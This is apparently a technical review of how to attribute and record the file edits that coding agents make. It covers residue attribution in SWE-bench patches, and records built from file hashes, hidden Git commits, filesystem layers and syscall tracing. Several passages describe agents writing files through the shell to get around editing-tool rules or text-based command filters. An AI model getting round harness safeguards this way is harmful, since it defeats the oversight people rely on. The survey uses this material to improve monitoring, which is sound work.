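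## Tracing each line of the final patch to the step that wrote it

The replay by Gupta and colleagues follows a fix as it takes shape. A reviewer can also work backward from the finished patch to find the step that wrote each line. For example, a reviewer who finds an odd check may want to know whether the agent added it as part of the solution or added it to test an idea and left it in by mistake.

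Goel and colleagues at Microsoft built Delta Residue Attribution (DRA) to trace each line of the final patch to the step that wrote it. Residue is any part of the patch that the task didn't need. If most of it is left over from debugging, the harness could remove it by cleaning up after the agent's experiments. If agents write most of it as part of the fix, that cleanup would remove little, and the models themselves would have to change.

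### How the method works

For a run that solved its task, DRA has six steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the base files. Along the way, note which step most recently wrote each line and which step removed each base line that disappears. Git's `blame` command gives similar information for commits.
2. Drop the run unless every replayed file equals the submitted one.
3. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. If only one unchanged line separates two blocks, merge them. A new or deleted file is a single block.
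4. Credit each block to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines.
5. Label that step with its role in the run, such as reproducing the bug or writing the fix.
6. Put one block back to its base version, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the task's tests. Do this for every block in turn.

The last step decides whether a block is needed. Let S_T ⊖ u be the final files with block u put back to its base version, and let O be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Then

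n(u) = 1 − O(S_T ⊖ u),

and n(u) = 1 means that the block is needed, because the patch fails without it.

This method overstates how much code is superfluous, because a block may do something the developer wanted even if the tests pass without it. When Goel and colleagues applied the method to developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 434 of the 1,317 code blocks, or 33%.

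### An example patch with four blocks

In the paper's invented example, `parse_date("")` raises a `ValueError` when it should return `None`, and the task's test checks for `None`. The agent takes seven steps:

| Step | Action | Role | Block in the final patch | Tests without the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explores the code | | None | |
| 2 | Reproduces the error with a script | | None | |
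| 3 | Adds a type guard | Probe | u₁ | Pass |
| 4 | Adds a debug log | Probe | u₄ | Pass |
| 5 | Writes the fix | Fix | u₂ | Fail |
| 6 | Renames a local variable | Refine | u₃ | Pass |
| 7 | Deletes the script | | None | |

DRA labels only the steps behind a surviving block, which is why three rows have no role. One block in four is needed. The other three are residue, and two of them come from Probe steps, which count as debugging. The debug share,

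ρ = unneeded blocks from debugging steps / all unneeded blocks,

is therefore 2/3.

Small changes to the example would give a different answer. If the rename at step 6 had also changed a name inside the type guard, the guard's latest step would be 6, and ρ would fall to 1/3. If only one unchanged line separated the guard from the fix, the two would form one block, and the guard would count as needed because the tests fail without that block.

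Removing blocks one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the debug log relied on an `import logging` line at the top of the file. Removing only the import would probably crash the function, so the import would count as needed, even though the agent added it only for debugging.

### Which runs the method could trace

The study covers 7,660 solved runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 are on SWE-bench Verified and 932 are on Deep-SWE, whose tasks span five programming languages.

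On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues began with 7,164 solved runs, and 6,925 of them (96.7%) replayed exactly. Of the 239 that didn't, 228 ended with different files, six failed an internal check, and five had patches with binary content. The team later excluded another 197 runs because the agent's complete patch failed when they regraded it.

A replay can match the final state even if some of its intermediate states are wrong. An error in a temporary line doesn't affect attribution as long as the surviving lines still have the right step numbers.

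Files written through the shell are the exception. For such a file, DRA works backwards from the final version and credits the state it recovers to the last shell command that names the file and writes to it. Suppose an agent makes three structured edits to a file and then changes one word with `sed`. DRA credits the surviving lines of all three edits to the `sed` command. If DRA can't recover that state, it still judges whether each of the file's blocks is needed, but doesn't trace the blocks to a step.

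Tracing is harder on Deep-SWE's longer tasks. The team kept all the solved runs, and 311 of the 932 patches (33.4%) contain at least one block that DRA couldn't trace to a step. Overall, DRA traced 85.1% of the blocks and 87.3% of those in code files.

### Where the unneeded code came from

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were not needed to pass the tests. Of these 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps that wrote the fix and only 154 (3.9%) came from debugging steps. The table counts code blocks by the role of the step to which DRA attributes them.

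| Role | SWE-bench Verified, needed | SWE-bench Verified, unneeded | Deep-SWE, needed | Deep-SWE, unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 7,869 | 2,547 |
| Refine (revises an existing fix) | 1,074 | 438 | 2,146 | 796 |
| Probe (tests a hypothesis) | 182 | 120 | 494 | 78 |
| Reproduce | 76 | 33 | 122 | 52 |
| Cleanup (reverts earlier changes) | 71 | 79 | 477 | 81 |

(It omits two of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified, so its debugging rows add up to 153.)

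On SWE-bench Verified, the debugging steps (Probe and Reproduce) wrote 411 of the blocks that survive in the final patches, less than 3% of the total. Of these, 154 (about 37%) are unneeded, compared with 25% of the surviving blocks from Fix steps. The unneeded debugging blocks are concentrated in 55 patches. The other debugging blocks are needed, meaning the agent's experiments became part of its solutions.

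The result changes considerably if tests are included. Before the study, Goel and colleagues registered two thresholds: a debug share of at least 40% would support the idea that residue comes mostly from debugging, and a share below 15% would count against it. The share was 25.7% across all kinds of blocks, which is between the two thresholds. When they counted only code, it was 3.9%, well below the lower one.

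The paper discloses this switch, and there is a good reason for it. SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so almost no edit to a test can count as needed. Of the 4,898 unneeded blocks from debugging steps, 4,676 were in test files. But the finding then applies only to non-test code and doesn't show whether agents leave too many tests behind.

The weakness of the benchmark's tests has a limited effect on the debug share. For each of 3,559 blocks counted as unneeded, GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model, wrote short scripts that called the changed code in three versions: the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. For 1,263 of these blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably belonged there. Even if all 1,263 came from fix steps, removing them from the count would raise the debug share only to 5.7%.

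Those scripts also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on tracing steps. In 89% of cases, removing the unneeded block changed what the code did, for example whether it raised an exception. Goel and colleagues describe the rest as guards without effect and duplicate checks. Neither sounds much like forgotten print statements, although a leftover guard like the one in the `parse_date` patch could belong to either group.

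### Blocks that more than one step wrote

An agent usually debugs first and repairs afterwards, so when both steps change the same block, the latest-writer rule attributes it to the repair. If the agent adds a guard as an experiment at step 3 and renames a variable in it at step 9, the rule attributes the guard to step 9, even if the agent never reconsidered whether the guard should be there.

Research on human version control gives some idea of how often the last change to a line hides where its code came from. *cregit* (German, Adams and Stewart, 2019) compared ordinary line-by-line blame with a version that tracks each token, meaning a single name, number or symbol in the code. Across five large open-source systems, blame by line found the commit that introduced a token with an accuracy of 75% to 91%, while blame by token reached 94.5% to 99.2%. DRA's rule is coarser than either, because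 a late change to one line gets credit for the whole block.

Finer tracing can separate contributions that the rule merges. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) contains 279 artificial Git histories with known answers, built to test programs that trace a bug back to the commits that caused it. In one history, two commits each write part of a faulty condition on the same line. Blame by token finds both commits, while blame by line finds only the second.

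Over the whole set, though, switching one tracing program from lines to tokens gained 31 histories and lost 23. Many of the losses involved bugs whose repair only adds tokens, as when `return locked;` becomes `return !locked;`. The program starts from what the repair deletes, so in these cases it had nothing to trace. DRA would avoid this problem because it also traces added text.

Even a perfect record of who last wrote each token wouldn't show who decided what the code does. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* when they used blame to find the pull requests behind known bugs. They had a language model check whether each pull request introduced the faulty logic, added code that was correct at the time, or only moved or reformatted existing code. The same check on DRA's blocks would distinguish a fix step that wrote a guard from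 one that only re-indented it.

After every step, DRA's replay records which step wrote each line, so somebody could list all the steps that contributed to a block without collecting new data. Goel and colleagues report only the latest of these steps. Their figures therefore support the claim that agents last touched most unneeded code while writing or revising the fix, but not that agents first wrote it then.

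The weaker claim may be enough for a harness designer. A clean-up that removes only blocks untouched since debugging would find little to remove. Undoing each failed experiment immediately might prevent more than the 154 blocks, because it would also prevent those that a later step revised. The team planned to test an instruction to do this but didn't.

The replay can also be used without the latest-writer rule or the role labels. In 4,860 of the 6,728 runs, the agent's own tests all passed at some point after its first edit to the source code, and in 3,035 of those runs it kept editing. The team rebuilt the files as they were at that first success and graded the results for 3,031 runs. Of these, 97.3% already passed the task's tests, and together they had 7,269 code blocks, compared with 7,419 in the final patches.

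Most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent first saw its tests pass, so late polishing is an unlikely source. It could still have come from early debugging. In 1,259 of the 2,939 runs with a changed patch that still solved the task, the later edits cancelled each other out, so the final diff doesn't show them.

### How far to trust the role labels

Two fixed rules assign some of the labels. A step that creates a file counts as Reproduce if the agent runs that file within three steps. An edit that adds only print, logging or debugger lines counts as Probe. GPT-6.1 Sol labels everything else. It reads the issue, a summary of the earlier steps, the edit and its result, and what the agent wrote afterwards, including its closing message.

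This hindsight may bias the labels towards Fix, which the prompt reserves for changes the agent treats as part of its intended solution. If an agent keeps a change and its closing message describes that change as part of the solution, the model can reasonably label the step Fix, even if it was an experiment at the time.

No person has checked the labels. The registered plan included a hand audit of 150 steps, which the team replaced with a second model. Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 10,000 randomly chosen steps and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 84.4% of them. Part of any such agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

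κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.69, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the steps. The debug share depends on whether each step was debugging or not. The models agreed on this 89.1% of the time, but κ was only 0.55 because most steps fall into the same category, so chance alone would produce about 76% agreement.

The direction of the disagreements is reassuring, however. For about 1,090 of the 10,000 steps, one model chose a debugging label and the other did not. In 786 of these, GPT-6.1 Sol had chosen Reproduce and Claude Opus 5.5 chose Fix, so using Claude's labels for them would lower the debug share. At most about 300 steps, or 3% of the total, could raise it.

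The share among code blocks would reach 15% only if about 440 of the other 3,833 unneeded blocks, or one in nine, came from mislabelled debugging steps. That rate is well above the 3% in the sample, but the sample included steps that edited tests, and the two models may share a bias.

The boundary between the roles matters more. Some people would call revising a fix after a failed test debugging. If Refine steps count as debugging, debugging's share rises from 3.9% to 14.8%, just under the registered threshold. Fix steps still account for 83% of the unneeded code, so the main finding holds, but "almost none" depends on how debugging is defined.

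The test edits give another reason not to read the labels as a timeline. Goel and colleagues describe the 4,676 test blocks from debugging steps as regression tests written before the fix, but many were probably written after it. Only 908 of the patches with traceable tests contain a test block from before the last needed code edit. If all 4,676 blocks came before the fix, those patches would average about five each, while the average patch has about two test blocks in all. The later tests probably received the label Reproduce because that role also covers tests that check the issue.

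### Runs that the study leaves out

The 3.3% of runs that didn't replay came disproportionately from the seven GPT models, which account for 157 of the 239 failures. Their runs failed to replay 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the other eleven models. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna had the highest failure rates, at about 11%. The paper gives no reason for the difference. If failures are more common in runs with complicated shell commands, the study leaves out the runs where tracing is hardest.

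Even so, there are too few of them to overturn the main result. Including the 197 runs whose complete patch failed on regrading, 436 solved runs are missing. To raise the debug share to 15%, those runs would have to contain about 520 unneeded code blocks from debugging alone. That is 1.2 per run, twice the average number of unneeded code blocks from all sources in the runs the team kept.

Comparisons between models are less robust. GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest average share of needed code blocks, 0.946, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 0.929. Luna's average excludes 42 runs that failed to replay, and if those runs averaged below about 0.80, Luna would lose first place. Deciding whether a block is needed doesn't require a replay, so the team could have graded those patches anyway, as it did for patches from other harnesses.

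Untraced code blocks matter more on Deep-SWE. The debug share there is 3.7% among the blocks that DRA could trace. Suppose, pessimistically, that about a quarter of the untraced blocks are unneeded, the same proportion as among the traced ones, and that all of those came from debugging. The debug share would then be about 16%. The fix would still be the main source of unneeded code, but the data can't show that debugging contributes as little as it does on SWE-bench Verified.

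The analysis leaves out unsolved runs, which make up about a fifth of all attempts on SWE-bench Verified. On Deep-SWE, the models with enough solved tasks to compare failed between 32% and 79% of the time. The test for needed blocks doesn't work on these runs because a complete patch that already fails will almost always fail with one block removed too. So n(u) would be 1 for nearly every block, and the whole patch would look necessary.

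Agents in these runs may well leave more debugging code behind, especially if they run out of time mid-experiment. The replay and step labels would still work on such patches, so researchers could count how many blocks from Probe and Reproduce steps remain at the end. For now, the finding that scratch scripts and debug prints rarely survive applies only to solved runs, and only to Copilot CLI, because the comparisons with other harnesses used final patches without tracing steps.

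## Changes made through the shell and how to observe them

DRA and the other replay methods can only infer what a shell command did from the command's text and the files at the end of the run. Watching the files while the agent works gives better evidence. A recorder can hash the files before and after each action, commit them to a hidden repository after each step, place a recording layer under the project's folder, or have the operating system log every write.

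### Why a command's text doesn't show what it changed

The command `sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 60/' settings.py` includes the filename, the old text and the new text, which is about as much information as a shell write gives. But if the file contains `timeout=30`, without the spaces, `sed` changes nothing and still reports success. If three lines contain the old text, it changes all three.

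It's harder to tell from most commands what changed. `cp /tmp/new.py parse.py` includes the name of the file it overwrites, but the new text is in another file, which the agent may have deleted since. A script can build its target's path from variables while it runs. A formatter run on a whole folder rewrites whichever files break its rules, and those rules depend on its version and settings. A code generator's output also depends on its input files.

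A command's exit code, the number that reports success or failure, isn't reliable evidence of what the command changed. A script that crashes after updating three of ten files reports a failure, even though those three files have changed. A command can also report success when a file doesn't end up with the expected contents. In a run on the project mailmerge that Thupakula examined, the agent copied a temporary file over `mailmerge/__main__.py`, and the command returned 0, the code for success. An earlier read had shown code in `mailmerge/__main__.py`, but the next two showed it was empty. Anyone replaying the run from the command alone would probably have assumed that the file contained the agent's new code.

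Companies that build harnesses have the same difficulty when they try to block dangerous commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a shell command got around a rule that applied only to the built-in tools, for example by writing to a file that the editing tool had refused to change. In 52, the problem was a filter that judged commands by their text. These filters are complex, with 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code for Codex and 122 rules in about 5,600 lines for VS Code Copilot.

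Text filters miss some commands that change files. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, looks harmless but also runs build scripts that can change files outside the project. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so counts of reports don't measure how often these failures happen.

### How often agents edit through the shell

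No one seems to have published a general rate for how often agents edit files through the shell, and it would depend heavily on the harness. Mini-SWE-Agent makes every edit through the shell, as do the agents in one of the conditions compared in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). An agent that also has an editing tool may turn to the shell because that tool keeps failing.

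Thupakula counted cases of this kind in 500 runs of Pi. The runs come from an experiment with PAUSE, a system that stops the agent at its first request to edit a source file and gives it a plan. In 239 runs, PAUSE recorded no such trigger, yet 136 of those runs ended with changes to existing Python files. Thupakula searched their logs for an explanation:

| What the log shows for a changed file | Runs |
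|---|---|
| A recognisable shell write and no successful call to the editing tool | 75 |
| A successful call to the editing tool | 14 |
| Neither | 47 |

Among the 122 runs with no successful editor call, narrower searches left 47 unexplained. Adding `cp` and `mv` to the search explained 22 of these. In 24 of the remaining 25, the agent appears to have written the file from Python, using either an inline command or a helper script it had created earlier. In the last run, a helper script assembled the path while running.

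These shares aren't estimates of a general rate, because selecting runs without a trigger favours runs in which the editing tool failed. In 128 of the 136 runs, the tool had returned an error for a file that the run later changed. Nearly all of these errors were about the format of the tool's arguments. With a working tool, the same agent might have used the shell much less.

The counts also describe likely writes, because nobody recorded the files before and after each command. To find firmer evidence, Thupakula looked for cases where the agent ran the same read command immediately before and after a write. Of 211 candidate write commands that reported no error, only nine fell between identical reads that returned different text. The other 202 may well also have changed files, but the logs don't show whether they did. Even in the nine cases, a program missing from the log could have made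 the change.

*Before the First Edit?* is a single-author preprint. Thupakula says that ChatGPT and Codex helped with the analysis code, the first review of the logs and the drafting, and no second person independently checked the classifications. The figures are best read as evidence of what a search of command text misses.

A second dataset in the paper supports that reading. SI2CA, a system for collecting good agent runs, counts an agent's edits by searching its shell commands for fixed strings. The list includes `python -c` but not `python3 -c`, although both can run the same code. Among 10,240 runs that changed an existing Python file, 473 (4.6%) contained a probable write that the list missed. The agents had only a shell, so every edit was a shell write. The 4.6% is therefore the share of runs that contained one of a few kinds of overlooked command, and other kinds would add to it.

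### Hashing files before and after every action

Thupakula proposes hashing the files immediately before and after every action, whatever tool the agent uses. The files that changed during action t are then

C(t) = { f : h(f, before t) ≠ h(f, after t) },

where h is the hash of file f, and a missing file has a value of its own, so that created and deleted files count as well. The command's text and exit code play no part in this. A failed command that changed a file is in the record, and a successful command that changed nothing is not.

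To test the method, Thupakula created 39 cases by running 13 actions on a file from each of three Python packages. The actions included copies, helper scripts, an in-place edit with Perl, a rewrite with identical text, and a command that wrote part of its output and then failed. The package's file changed in 24 cases and stayed the same in 15, and in every case the hashes correctly showed whether it had changed.

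Searching for SI2CA's strings did much worse. Of the 30 shell commands in the test, 21 changed the package's file, and the search found only six of those 21. It also flagged three of the nine that changed nothing, because `tee`, which writes its input to a file, had written back the same text. The test deliberately uses difficult commands, so a text search would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary runs.

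In the 408 runs that Thupakula re-executed, the first change to a Python file always came through the editing tool, so the paper doesn't show how well the method handles shell writes by a capable agent in a full project.

Hashing every file instead of only the Python files would also catch changes to templates, settings or generated JavaScript, but it takes longer in a large project. Thupakula suggests using a file watcher, a program that reports which paths have changed, and hashing only the files it reports.

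Writes that are reversed within a single action are a harder problem. Agents often chain commands, as in this line:

```
sed -i 's/30/60/' settings.py && pytest; git checkout settings.py
```

If `settings.py` had no earlier edits, its hash is the same before and after the line runs. The test ran on a version of the file that the recorder never hashed, so a reader of the record would attribute the result to the wrong code. Splitting the line into three actions would solve this, but the recorder would have to intervene in how the shell runs commands.

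Hashing files before and after each action also works during training, where an agent may make a very large number of runs. Codeflow, the harness in *SWE-MILE* (2026), compares fingerprints of the repository around each tool call and attributes any changed files to that call, whether the agent has a full set of tools or only a shell. It also forbids the agent from moving Git's current commit, so the base state stays fixed for the whole run.

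### A hidden commit after every step

To keep the text as well, a recorder has to copy the files. Dreadnode's *AgentLens* (2026) describes an open-source harness that does this automatically. It runs Claude Code and, since June 2026, Codex, and it keeps a shadow repository in the folder where it saves the run's results.

Git normally stores its data in a `.git` folder inside the project. Two settings, `GIT_DIR` and `GIT_WORK_TREE`, let a program keep the data in one place and track files in another. As *Shadow Git*, the documentation of this part of AgentLens, explains, the agent therefore never sees the second repository. The recording works like this:

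1. Before the first session, AgentLens commits everything in the project's folder as a baseline.
2. After each step in which the agent used a tool, it looks for files that differ from the last stored version.
3. For each changed file, it logs the session, the step, the path and the diff.
4. It stores the new state with a tag, so that somebody can later restore the folder as it was at that step.

In the six-change session, this would recover all six changes with their text, including those made by `sed` and the formatter, whereas replaying the logged calls recovered four.

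Keeping the repository hidden matters because visible commits can change what the agent does. *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for coding agents, also commits after every tool call, with messages written by a language model, but it commits to a new branch in the agent's own workspace. In the six-change session, step 5 runs `git checkout` on `parse.py` to restore the original. If a recorder had committed version D after step 3, that command would restore D instead, and the attempt with `strip()` would stay in the file. If the agent ran `git diff` to review its work, the output would be empty because the recorder had just committed the changes.

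AgentLens can still credit a change to the wrong step. Dreadnode's *Changelog* (2026) notes that write detection didn't work for Codex until developers added the names of two of its tools, so detection seems to depend on a list of tool names. If a tool that isn't on the list writes a file, AgentLens would presumably detect the change only after a later step and credit it to that step. Two tool calls in one step would also share an entry. Like other Git snapshots, these commits usually leave out ignored files, which often include generated code.

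Dreadnode gives no figure for how much the recording slows an agent down. Copying everything each time would be slow. *RippleCP* (2026), which archives an agent's workspace at checkpoints, took 4.38 seconds on average to create one, even though it left out Git data, virtual environments and caches. In a run with 100 actions, a checkpoint after each would add more than seven minutes. A shadow commit should be faster because Git stores only the files that changed, although it still has to scan the folder for them.

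The delay matters because, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out, an agent can't continue until its state is safely stored. But most of the overhead in such systems comes from saving running programs as well as files, and reconstructing edits requires only the files. In one method that *DeltaBox* measured, restoring a checkpoint took 14.2 seconds. Copying the files took about 0.6 seconds (4%), and the rest was spent restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions.

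### Recording layers under the project's folder

A filesystem can store changes separately as programs make them, so there is no need to search the folder for them afterwards. The usual technique is copy-on-write. The original files stay unchanged in a base layer. When a program first writes to a file, the filesystem copies that file into a new layer and applies that write and all later ones to the copy.

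BranchFS, the filesystem described in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), builds such layers for agents that try several solutions in parallel. When a program opens a file, BranchFS looks in the current layer, then in each older layer in turn, and finally in the base folder. If a program deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the current layer so that the older version doesn't reappear.

A harness could use the same technique to record edits by starting a new layer before every action. After step 4 of the six-change session, the layer would contain only the new `report.py`, regardless of which program wrote it.

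Layers also give some evidence of writes that an action reverses. In the chained command above, `sed` writes to `settings.py` and `git checkout` restores it. The restored file would probably still be in the layer, with the same text as the version in the layers below. Its presence would show that something wrote to the file during the action, though the version the test ran on is gone. A program that rewrites a file with the same text would leave the same trace, so a recorder has to compare contents before it counts a change.

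YoloFS, a Linux kernel filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, comes close to this design. It holds back all changes until the user approves them, and it takes snapshots that show what each command did to the files. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, YoloFS held all the changes for the user to review. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tests. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agents like part of the task. The record was complete in these tests, which were designed to hide changes, but 11 is a small sample.

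Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS barely slows file operations and still works with hundreds of snapshots. BranchFS has more overhead because it copies a whole file even if the agent changes one character. This adds little overhead for source code, but *BunshinRL* (2026), whose sandbox also copies whole files, warns that it can be slow for large files.

Reads can also slow down, because an unchanged file may lie under many layers. *TClone* (2026) reports that a first read from a 1 MB file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50. Reads were no slower for files that already had a copy in the current layer. If every action adds a layer, an agent would reach 50 in a fairly ordinary run, and a test suite that reads thousands of files might take noticeably longer.

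According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), one advantage of layers over Git is that they can handle binary files, which many agents work with and Git handles badly. The paper's sandbox intercepts every file operation by the programs inside it, so the file type doesn't matter. Any layer records only what happens inside the folder or sandbox it covers. If a layer covers only the project, it won't record a command's change to a settings file in the user's home folder.

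A detailed filesystem record can still fail to show which action changed a file. AgentFS keeps an agent's files in a database, together with the start and end time of each tool call. According to Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes*, the AgentFS `diff` command lists the files that differ from the original, which gives the net change. The database also stores when each file last changed. An investigator could use that time to match a file's last write to a tool call, but not its earlier writes. The example timestamps are in whole seconds, so several calls in quick succession could match the same write.

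### Tracing writes in the operating system

To change a file on disk, a program normally makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for operations such as opening, writing, renaming or deleting a file. A record of system calls can therefore show events within a single command in order, along with the process that caused each one.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. Each entry contains the process, the call, the file or other resource, the result and the time. The record includes the files that a helper script reads or writes, which the agent's own log leaves out.

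Tests of AgentSpy on 77 tasks with three models showed no significant difference in running time with and without the monitoring (p ≥ 0.16). The monitoring could still cause a small slowdown that is hidden by the normal variation in how long agents take on the same task.

AgentSpy's log omits most calls on files that are already open, including writes, so it shows that a program opened a file for writing but not whether the program wrote anything. Its summary of a run combines all processes and gives only the number of times the agent used each file, so anyone looking for the order of edits needs the raw log.

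*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts a write only if at least one byte reached the file, and a rename only if it succeeded. It checks this when the system call returns, using eBPF, a way of running small, verified programs inside the Linux kernel. eBPF was the only approach that fully met the criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026).

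Tracking renames is essential for shell edits because, on Linux, `sed -i` normally writes the new text to a temporary file and then renames that file to replace the original. A monitor that watched only for writes to `parse.py` would miss step 3 of the six-change session. Agent-Warden marks the file itself, and the mark stays with the file when it is renamed.

In the workloads that Cui and colleagues tested, Agent-Warden slowed programs by 0.2% to 3.5% and increased system processor time by 0.6% to 3.7%. The evidence for its coverage is weaker. In a constructed scenario, it recovered a chain of events, missing from the agent's own log, that passed from one process to another through a file. But it tracks only regular files, and the six operations it is built around (starting, replacing and ending a process, and reading, writing and renaming files) don't include deletion.

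Neither system stores the text that a program wrote. For step 3, a trace could show that the agent's shell started `sed` and that `sed` replaced `parse.py` at a certain time, but an investigator would need a copy of the file to find out that the debug line was gone. *Lux* has the same limitation because it captures metadata about file activity. It is an open-source tool that runs an agent in a container and combines records from Linux's audit system and eBPF into one timeline.

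A trace also has to be connected to the agent's tool calls. *AgentSight* (Cui et al., 2025) records the traffic between the agent and its model alongside the system calls, then links the two based on which process started which, how close together in time the events were, and whether the arguments match. Most of this matching would be unnecessary if the harness logged the process ID of every command it started.

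### When two programs write at the same time

Suppose the formatter in step 4 takes three seconds to rewrite `report.py`, and during that time the developer fixes a typo in `parse.py` and saves the file. The agent's action and the developer's edit overlap in time.

| Recorder | What it records for step 4 | Can it tell the two writers apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes around each action | Both files changed | No |
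| Shadow commit after each step | Both changes, with their text | No |
| A separate layer for the agent | The new `report.py` | Yes, if the developer works outside the layer |
| System-call trace | Two processes, with files and times | Yes, but without the text |

Comparing hashes or commits attributes every change made during an action to the agent. An extra snapshot can separate out the developer's changes, but only if the developer and the agent don't edit at the same time. *Tracybot* takes one just before the agent's edits, so the developer's earlier changes are recorded separately. If the developer saves a file between that snapshot and the next, that change is still attributed to the agent.

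Programs that the agent leaves running in the background cause a similar problem. At step 3, for example, an agent may start a development server that regenerates a file whenever the source code changes. When the agent edits the source at step 7, the server rewrites the generated file a moment later. Comparing hashes would attribute the change to step 7, or to step 8 if the server is slow. A trace would link it to the process from step 3. Both steps contributed, so a reconstruction needs to record both the process that wrote the file and the edit that triggered the write.

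A snapshot can also catch such a server halfway through writing. *BunshinRL* avoids this by freezing the running programs while it takes one.

Process records can wrongly attribute a developer's changes to the agent. Agent-Warden marks every process the agent starts, every file a marked process writes, and every process that reads a marked file. If a developer opens the agent's code in an editor, Agent-Warden marks the editor and everything the developer saves from then on. This caution makes sense for security, because the agent's text may have influenced what came next. But the marks don't reliably show who wrote a file, so a researcher would have to check the individual events to see which process made each write.

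The hardest case is two programs writing to the same file. If the developer saves `report.py` while the formatter is working on it, the formatter may overwrite the developer's version with its own. Separate layers would keep both versions, but somebody would have to merge them. In a shared folder, a trace can show that both programs wrote the file and which one finished last, but the developer's version is lost unless a recorder copied the file between the two writes.

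## Attribution records written while the agent edits

A filesystem recorder has to infer which program changed a file, and sometimes it can't. The agent's harness has this information when the edit happens, because it carries out the agent's tool calls. Some coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, let users attach hooks, which are commands that run automatically before or after a tool call. A hook can record which agent is about to edit and which session the edit belongs to.

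Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, uses hooks in this way. Aidan Cunniffe started it in July 2025 to find out how much of his code came from AI. The Cursor and Claude Code dashboards counted the lines their agents inserted, but those totals were never close to the number of added lines GitHub showed for the same period. Git AI reached version 1.0 on 8 November 2025.

### From checkpoints to a Git note

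Git AI stores a checkpoint before and after each tool call that might write a file. A checkpoint is a diff between the current files and the previous checkpoint, with a mark for whether an AI or a human made the changes. According to Git AI's current documentation, the hooks cover edit, write and shell calls. The process has four steps:

1. The agent requests a call of one of these kinds. A hook stores a checkpoint and marks any changes since the last one as human.
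2. The harness carries out the call.
3. Another hook runs `git ai checkpoint`, which marks the new changes as the agent's and records the agent, the model and the prompt.
4. When somebody commits, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into line ranges for each session and attaches them to the commit as a Git note.

The hooks run on every call without debouncing, so two edits half a second apart get separate checkpoints as long as the calls don't overlap.

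In an invented example, two sessions and a developer work on a new file, `dates.py`, before anyone commits it.

| Checkpoint | When | Change since the previous checkpoint | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After session 1's write | Five lines added | Session 1 |
| 2 | Before session 2's edit | A comment added as line 3 | Human |
| 3 | After session 2's edit | A check added as line 6 | Session 2 |

The finished file has seven lines:

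```
1  import re
2
3  # Finds the first four-digit year
4  def year(s):
5      m = re.search(r"\d{4}", s)
6      if m is None: return None
7      return int(m.group())
```

The note on the commit then contains

```
dates.py
  session_1 1-2,4-5,7
  session_2 6
```

The comment on line 3 is in neither range, so it counts as the developer's. Below the ranges, a real note also has data on each session, including the agent, model, human author and a link to the full conversation, which stays outside Git.

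The line numbers apply only to that commit. If somebody later adds ten lines at the top of the file, the check moves to line 16. To find its author, `git-ai blame` first runs `git blame`, which returns the commit that last changed line 16 and the line's number in that commit, 6. It then looks up line 6 in that commit's note and finds session 2.

### Keeping the notes when history changes

Git attaches a note to a commit's hash, so a rebase, squash or amendment would leave the old notes behind. Git AI therefore writes new ones after each such operation, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds.

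Copying the old note is enough only if the line numbers are still right. Suppose the ten extra lines in `dates.py` were written by hand in a second commit, and the developer squashes the two commits into one. The new note then has to list lines 11–12, 14–15 and 17 for session 1 and line 16 for session 2.

According to the 1.0 announcement, Git AI handles a rebase by first saving the attribution of every line at the tip of the old branch. It then goes through the new commits in order, looks for those lines in each commit's diff, and writes the matches into that commit's note. It records nothing for commits that the user dropped. After a cherry-pick, which copies a single commit to another branch, Git AI uses blame to find the agent's lines among the copied ones. After a reset, which can undo a commit but keep its changes in the working tree, it turns that commit's note back into checkpoints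 so that the next commit can use them.

Git AI identifies AI code without heuristics during editing, but it uses them during a rebase, despite advertising that it uses none. If a developer adjusts an agent's line while resolving a conflict, Git AI still matches the line to the original AI author, so the note credits the agent with text that a person has partly rewritten. This may be sensible, but it relies on a judgement about similar text, which hooks were supposed to make unnecessary.

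Git AI also has to be running wherever the history changes. Developers install it on each machine, so if a colleague without it rebases the branch, presumably nothing on that machine writes new notes. Merges on a hosting website are a more common case. According to Git AI's documentation from late 2025, pressing the squash button on such a site didn't update the notes, but a bot in development would rebuild them from the old and new commit hashes. Bock and colleagues' count shows that these squash merges are frequent, so a team without the bot could have lost much of its attribution when the code reached the main branch.

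### Gaps in late 2025 and now

The earlier documentation, whose example commit dates from 14 October 2025, also listed everyday actions that broke attribution. The current page gives a shorter list.

| Case | Documentation from late 2025 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying AI code elsewhere | Attribution doesn't follow | Not among the gaps it names |
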